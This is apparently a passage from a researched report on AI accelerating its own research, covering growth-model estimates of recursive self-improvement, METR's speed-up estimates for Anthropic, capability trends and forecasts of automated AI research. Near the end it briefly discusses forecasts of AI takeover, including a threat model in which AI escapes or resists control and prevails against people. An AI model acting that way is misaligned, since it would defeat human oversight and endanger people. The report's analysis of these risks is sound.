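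Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. One reason may be that the agents in the case studies Salvaggio cites did the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Such agents can save researchers a great deal of time, even if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything.

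If that judgement remains with people, it will limit how far the speed-up can go. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", early hints that AI may soon make important contributions to model training by itself. Outsiders could check this by giving each new generation of models research questions with no published answers and asking experts to judge the resulting studies. If the experts began to accept most of them, AI would be taking over the part of research that has so far depended on people, and companies could speed up their research by well over a factor of 2.

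## Whether the feedback loop could sustain itself

Even if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, progress could continue at the new speed without accelerating further. It keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement slows it down. Economists describe that balance with a growth model, which produces either an explosion or a slowdown depending on a ratio that researchers have measured only roughly. The simplest version of the model leaves out computing power, tasks that only people can do, and the time it takes to train an AI model.

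### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, such as how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how productive they are.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
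- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the percentage growth that the same workforce can achieve from then on.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate in percentage terms:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

While people do the research, A keeps rising and E rises only if companies hire, so growth slows unless the workforce expands. Full automation changes this because better software also supplies more labour. If a model becomes twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and

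growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time research input doubles. At r = 2, doubling the research input doubles software quality twice, which quadruples the AI workforce. At r = 1/2, doubling the workforce takes four times the research input, and progress slows.

It is reasonable to treat E as proportional to A when software gets cheaper to run. For software that gets smarter, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the efficiency of training, which they admit is questionable. Ord remarks that a model built on efficiency really describes an explosion of labour. He thinks it may understate what is possible, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β,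 which is also above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

### Acceleration or slowdown

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Lowering λ alone to 0.80 reduces r to 0.79, and each doubling then takes 16% longer than the last.

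| | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.80 (r = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.4 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 78 months |
| Final pace compared with the first | 11 times as fast | The same | About a quarter as fast |

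According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. With r at 1.39, AI would make nearly that much progress in 17 months, as software would double in quality nine times and become 512 times as good.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first three doublings take 10.5 months in the accelerating case and 13.5 months in the steady one, so someone measuring progress during that time could easily miss an explosion that was already under way.

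The timeline also depends on the starting pace. One widely used estimate is that training efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. At that starting pace, the nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. But the calculation leaves out any jump in the workforce when AI takes over from people, which could make the first doubling much faster.

### How researchers estimate r

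Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research input grew:

r ≈ growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If efficiency and research input both triple each year, each doubling of input produces one doubling of efficiency, so r is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses these figures for AI.

Several groups have made more detailed estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared doubling times in different areas of software with the growth of research inputs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose values Chan and colleagues use, measured a field's research labour by the number of people publishing papers in it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with those of Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Erdil and colleagues (2024), and adds a new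 estimate.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

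Most central values are above 1, which is some evidence that a fully automated loop would accelerate. But most ranges also include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision includes 1.39 and 0.79, so the same data are compatible with both progress eleven times as fast after 17 months and a slowdown lasting years.

The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, even though additional researchers would be expected to duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ above 1, and neither does the original economic model as Ord describes it. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99, and the acceleration would disappear. Ho and Whitfill estimated the two numbers together, so a lower λ would probably come with a different β. Still, their high λ may partly reflect the effect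 of something other than labour that grew in the same years.

The most likely candidate is computing power. While the number of AI researchers grew, companies also bought far more chips, and some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a lot when there is plenty of computing power for training and relatively little when there isn't. If the stock of chips had stayed fixed, the same researchers would have achieved less, so the historical r is probably higher than r would be in a software-driven explosion.

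Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested how much scale matters by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. They estimated that methods for pretraining, the main stage of training, improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research input tripled each year, r would be 0.37 at the small scale and 0.83 at the large one. Both values are below 1, but they exclude improvements to later stages of training, where much recent progress happened.

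Including those later stages would raise r, as would better tools for AI agents. The true value could be higher if more capable AI researchers contribute more than the model assumes. Counting authors can push the estimate either way, since the count depends on which neighbouring fields are included. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

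### More researchers or better ones

The growth model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the growth model is right, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli's own model therefore splits research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software-driven explosion needs both to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but overall progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. Improving capability alone spreads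 a fixed number of automated researchers over more and more tasks.

The efficiency condition is close to the usual r. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and divides the result by the growth in staff at AI companies. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and staff at 0.86, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The rest comes from added computing power, which would not be available in a software-driven explosion. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

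That figure depends on METR's tasks resembling real research, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that horizons on real tasks are much shorter and growing more slowly. Still, the margin for error is considerable. With everything else unchanged, the capability condition would fail only if the horizon took more than about fifteen months to double.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Better data on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would therefore help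 answer the question more than better data on any other input.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough. Sceptics therefore need to show more than that some tasks will remain with people. However, the central estimate of 1.07 is much lower than the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use.

A loop with r at 1.07 would accelerate without outside help, but very slowly. With β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace would take about seven years to rise tenfold. That would require 47 doublings, making software more than 100 trillion times as good, and it would almost certainly hit physical limits first. An explosion that packs years of progress into months needs r to stay comfortably above 1 long enough to produce that progress.

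### Chips for experiments

None of these calculations includes the chips needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues leave them out of their equation for simplicity, and Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Yet Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training of the models it released took up only about 10%.

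This bottleneck is less serious if extra research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Suppose that labour and experiments start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much research labour with the same chips.

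| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a limit. At 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double output. Automating research could then produce a one-off gain, but not an explosion.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. If companies use many more chips per researcher when chips become relatively cheaper, the two are good substitutes. The results were inconclusive, ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

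Whether the feedback loop could sustain itself depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest model, better algorithms don't let the chips run more experiments, because they make the experiment and the newest model more efficient in the same proportion.

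*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of the problem, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if companies stopped adding chips, AI could keep inventing better methods, but models would eventually stop improving. In reality, some methods help at any scale, and some improvements need no experiments.

Companies could find out how much a shortage of chips slows their research. The paper suggests an experiment that gives randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and chips. The labour could be AI rather than human, which would make the experiment cheaper. At even lower cost, companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, a software-driven explosion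 would look much less likely.

The stock of chips isn't fixed. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more. This creates a second feedback loop, which could sustain the acceleration even if software alone could not. But this loop is slower because it depends on factories, power stations and investors. Local opposition can also delay it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

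### Tasks that stay with people

Tadepalli's model also shows how much people would hold AI back if they kept some of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them, total research output can rise by at most

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and AI that can do 90% of the tasks raises output at most tenfold. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, at which the same 90% raises the limit to more than 360 times. An abundance of analysis, say, might partly make up for a shortage of good research ideas. But the value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, so it is a weak basis for deciding how well one research task can stand in for another.

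AI may also improve only some of the algorithms involved in building a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that this would cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. As with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, even a perfect improvement to one part does not make the other parts more efficient. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

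Spurts are most likely where AI can easily check its work, such as in making models faster to run. Changes to a model's basic design are harder to check. A few months of rapidly falling running costs would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and steady improvement in both running costs and basic design would be much stronger evidence.

An acceleration could also improve AI at only certain skills. AI that is very good at optimising algorithms might produce increasingly efficient models that are still poor at work nobody can grade automatically. Such an explosion could transform mathematics and programming while most of the economy changed slowly.

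### The time around the loop

In the equation Chan and colleagues use, A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. With their values, this happens after 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. They do not expect this to happen in reality, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

Ord shows that the infinity comes from the form of the equation. Suppose there are A researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. Growth keeps accelerating and outpaces every exponential, but A is finite at every moment. A small change in the assumption about how researchers help one another is therefore enough to remove the infinity.

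Ord's more important point is that real improvement happens in steps. Engineers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help to build the next. A singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, would require infinitely many steps. The time per step would therefore have to shrink towards zero, and fast enough to keep the total time finite. Halving the time per step, as in Solomonoff's toy model, is enough. But if the steps take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

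If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the loop cannot produce a singularity, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the improvements keep getting larger, and Ord considers this the normal outcome for a loop that accelerates.

For AI companies, training runs might set the minimum, since they can take three months or more. In the growth model's accelerating case, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If better software could join the research workforce only every three months, and everything else stayed the same, including the initial pace, the nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17. They would still arrive more than a year earlier than at a steady pace.

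Some loops are much shorter. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it within seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. AI could also speed up training, though probably only up to a limit. He thinks progress will most plausibly accelerate while AI replaces slow human work and the generation time falls, then grow exponentially at a rapid but steady rate, and finally level off.

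This would still be an intelligence explosion if the steady phase were fast enough. Ord's result matters mainly for forecasts that extend a curve to a particular date. Such a curve may fit well for a year and then fail once the generation time stops falling.

### How strong the loop is today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the condition to a world in which people still do part of the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

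r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

In the growth model with full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the loop sustains itself if r > 1. Today the product is less than 1, because people and chips also limit how much a better AI model speeds up research.

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors use rough figures for these terms, setting r to 1 and measuring capability with the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's effective computing power adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of its algorithms does the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain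 itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point raises research productivity, Cunningham and his co-authors looked at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assume that AI did little for research productivity at the start of that period. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

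METR's November estimates are a better input because they concern the company's actual progress. Their central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so 1.67 can replace the survey's factor of 4. The table shows the result for several speed-ups, all spread over the same 16 points and with r at 1.

| Speed-up from AI | Where the figure comes from | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
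|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times | Low case based on METR's estimates | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| 1.67 times | Central case based on METR's estimates | 3% | 0.21 |
| 2.14 times | High case based on METR's estimates | 5% | 0.31 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's engineers | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | 16% | 1.01 |

Only the informal polls give an estimate that reaches the threshold of 1, and METR considered them very weak evidence. The polls are also about a newer model than Opus 4.8, so the twelvefold gain should be spread over more than 16 points, which would bring the estimate back below 1.

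Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on this scale. That is well below the figure from the engineers' survey but close to the central case based on METR's estimates.

There are good reasons to think 0.21 is too low, though. METR measured the overall pace of progress, including the part that comes from adding computing power. AI research assistants speed up only the rest, which comes from better software. If computing power accounted for half of progress, AI would have had to make software progress about 2.3 times as fast to raise the overall pace 1.67-fold. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.35.

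The calculation also averages over 16 points, but whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much the next point will add. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since late 2025. If nearly all of it came with the last eight points, the loop's strength would double to about 0.7. Raising r from 1 to 1.39 would then bring it to 0.96, almost enough for the loop to sustain itself. So with favourable but not absurd assumptions, METR's central estimates put Anthropic near the threshold, and with less favourable ones they put it about as far away as Naam does.

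A faster pace doesn't by itself show that r is higher, because research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is growing that quickly and progress has only doubled in speed, each unit of labour may be producing less than before. Outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI to work out r, and the companies don't publish this.

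A company could measure the strength of the loop more easily by testing it directly, giving a newer model to a random half of its research projects. If a model that scored 4.5 ECI points higher doubled those projects' output, and r were at least 1, the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself.

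## What trends and forecasts say about the next few years

If AI is speeding up its own development, its abilities should eventually start improving faster. Progress did speed up in 2024, but AI was doing very little research then, and the best public models have improved at roughly the same pace since. Even at that pace, AI systems could complete benchmark tasks that take a person weeks or months by mid-2028. Forecasts of when more advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, largely because forecasters have different milestones in mind.

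### The public trends

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year over the two years up to September 2026.

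Between GPT-5 and Astra, the best score rose by nearly 16 points a year, so a small recent speed-up is possible, but a doubling across the whole industry would have been easy to see. If every leading company had doubled its pace in October 2025, as METR estimates Anthropic roughly did, the best public model would have scored about 178 in September 2026. It would have scored about 170 at 1.4 times the old pace, the ratio METR found when it included all developers, and 165 with no speed-up. Astra scored 167, which is compatible with either of the lower two figures. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the public trend may lag behind a real acceleration by some months.

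METR's time horizons cover the same years in units of human working time.

| Model | Date | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

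The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR gave only a lower limit for Mythos because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate.

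Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the period measured. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the January table, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the same data and puts the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. The Information's figure from the November update is 3.6 months. The 89-day estimate covers the shortest period and predates METR's correction, so about four months is a safer estimate of the current pace.

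The ECI trend implies almost the same result. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, so the steep curve on METR's chart isn't evidence of an acceleration that is absent from the ECI.

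### Why progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight ways of describing progress since 2023. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error in predicting the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test, so a curve that only fit past data would score badly.

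The researchers applied it to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three. The two straight lines predicted best. In that model, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

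AI-run research is a poor explanation for the change in 2024, because code output per engineer at Anthropic did not begin to rise until 2025. The first reasoning models fit the timing much better. Epoch AI cannot say exactly which part of the new approach mattered, because companies increased both reinforcement learning and the length of models' reasoning within the same few months.

A new method that raised the pace once could also explain the result. A feedback loop should make the line keep bending, although several curves that do this predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. Epoch AI published the test in April 2026, so it leaves out most of the period in which METR thinks AI's contribution grew. But the test shows that progress can roughly double in speed without AI systems doing the research, which is a reason to be careful about crediting AI with Anthropic's more recent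 doubling.

### Extending the lines to mid-2028

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is simple:

later horizon = present horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The table shows the 50% horizon in June 2028 from two starting points, Mythos's lower limit and the reported working week for Astra.

| Doubling time | Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 | Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
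|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2,900 hours (17 working months) | 2,300 hours (13 working months) |
| 4 months | 1,700 hours (10 working months) | 1,500 hours (9 working months) |
| 7 months | 230 hours (6 working weeks) | 320 hours (8 working weeks) |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. A return to the older pace would still produce AI that can do some tasks lasting weeks, but a company could not give it a project that takes a researcher most of a year.

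A system that fails half the time is also far from dependable. Mythos's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%. If that ratio stayed the same, a 50% horizon of ten working months would mean an 80% horizon of about two months. Much professional work needs a success rate well above 80%.

The growth of time horizons could also speed up or slow down. Todd reports that many people expect it to keep speeding up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of his post replied that junior programmers who can finish several weeks of work alone cannot necessarily run a project that lasts years. Longer projects often need different skills, such as deciding what is worth building, and these may improve more slowly.

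Todd also proposed a test. When Mythos appeared, he estimated from its other scores that its 80% horizon should be about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR measured about three hours, one doubling less. A doubling represents roughly four months of progress, so on this measure Mythos was close to the existing trend.

In its November update, METR reported how models do on less tidy work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models are "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on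 such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can extend them to 2028 with much confidence.

Naam's adjusted figure for the 80% horizon was only 16 minutes on real research requests from OpenAI's own researchers. If that doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach about eight and a half hours by June 2028. At the same growth rate, the horizon on benchmark tasks would reach months of work. Naam's data suggest that the horizon on real requests is taking longer than four months to double.

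### What the forecasters are forecasting

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition without choosing research directions, and while people were still doing useful programming.

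Other forecasts concern much broader abilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one that requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about machines that outperform people at everything.

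| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
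| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |

Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder and the panel's date for general AI are compatible. A company might automate its programming in 2027 and take another two decades to build a system that also outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and managers. People who believe in a software-driven explosion think this unlikely, because they expect automated researchers to close the remaining gaps quickly. Their main disagreement with the panel is over the time between the two milestones.

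The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better than people at every task should also be better in every occupation. Yet the median dates researchers gave for these two milestones in the AI Impacts survey were 69 years apart, so many of them cannot have had a settled view about either.

These forecasts also depend on their assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80%, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does arrive before 2100. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the panel's unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

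A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They differed by five months on the earliest plausible date and by more than forty years on the latest.

The AI Futures Project also published a simple version of its reasoning. It takes the uplift that AI gives to software engineers, subtracts 1 to leave only the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate:

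months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months. The gain then takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028. The date becomes May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study that probably understated the effect. It becomes September 2027 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the forecast by more than a year and a half.

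### Forecasts of an explosion itself

Few surveys ask directly whether AI research will accelerate sharply. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, surveyed eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other subjects. They estimated the chance of a two-year period before 2029 with as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by growth in effective compute, which counts both bigger training runs and better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

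The two groups then considered what they would think if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Their medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. AI beating people on day-long research tasks would hardly have changed their minds, because many already expected it by 2027. With 18 participants, these numbers are only suggestive, but they suggest that both groups would take the result of a month-long test seriously.

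Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They use a demanding definition of an intelligence explosion, in which the process must eventually sustain itself without human intervention. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

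Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen rapid progress firsthand and watched earlier objections fail. Some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a person's reputation in their field. Neither group is a neutral sample. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations.

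Several participants suggested watching METR's time horizon, and some described a path from the one- or two-hour tasks AI could do then to research projects of 40 hours or more. If the reports about Astra are right, AI reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks roughly a year later. People still direct the research at AI companies, so reaching 40 hours was a poor marker of automation on its own. The participants had imagined whole research projects, which are much harder to specify and check than benchmark tasks.

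### After METR's November assessment

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. Lifland's median for this milestone, which is harder than the automated coder, had been about 2030. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

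They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
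| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company or on METR's estimate for it. The last result is also sensitive to a single assumption. Keeping only the runs in which AI's effect was also as small as 1.2-fold in May moved the date later.

From METR's figures, they calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Such an unlikely result may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and the August forecasts would need little revision.

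The tasks that Claude does not yet lead are likely to be the hardest to hand over, which is a further problem with extending a trend line towards full automation. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extended such a line from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Other people who took METR's report seriously changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that people use "timelines" to mean quite different things, including when a particular ability arrives, when people lose control and when they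 die.

The most alarming forecasts are about harm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. The article describes an overthrow by May as an outlier prediction. Even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think such extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months. For a forecast like Christiano's to come true, AI would have to progress rapidly, escape or resist control, and then succeed against human opposition. Evidence about the speed of progress supports only the first of these conditions.

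### How earlier forecasts turned out

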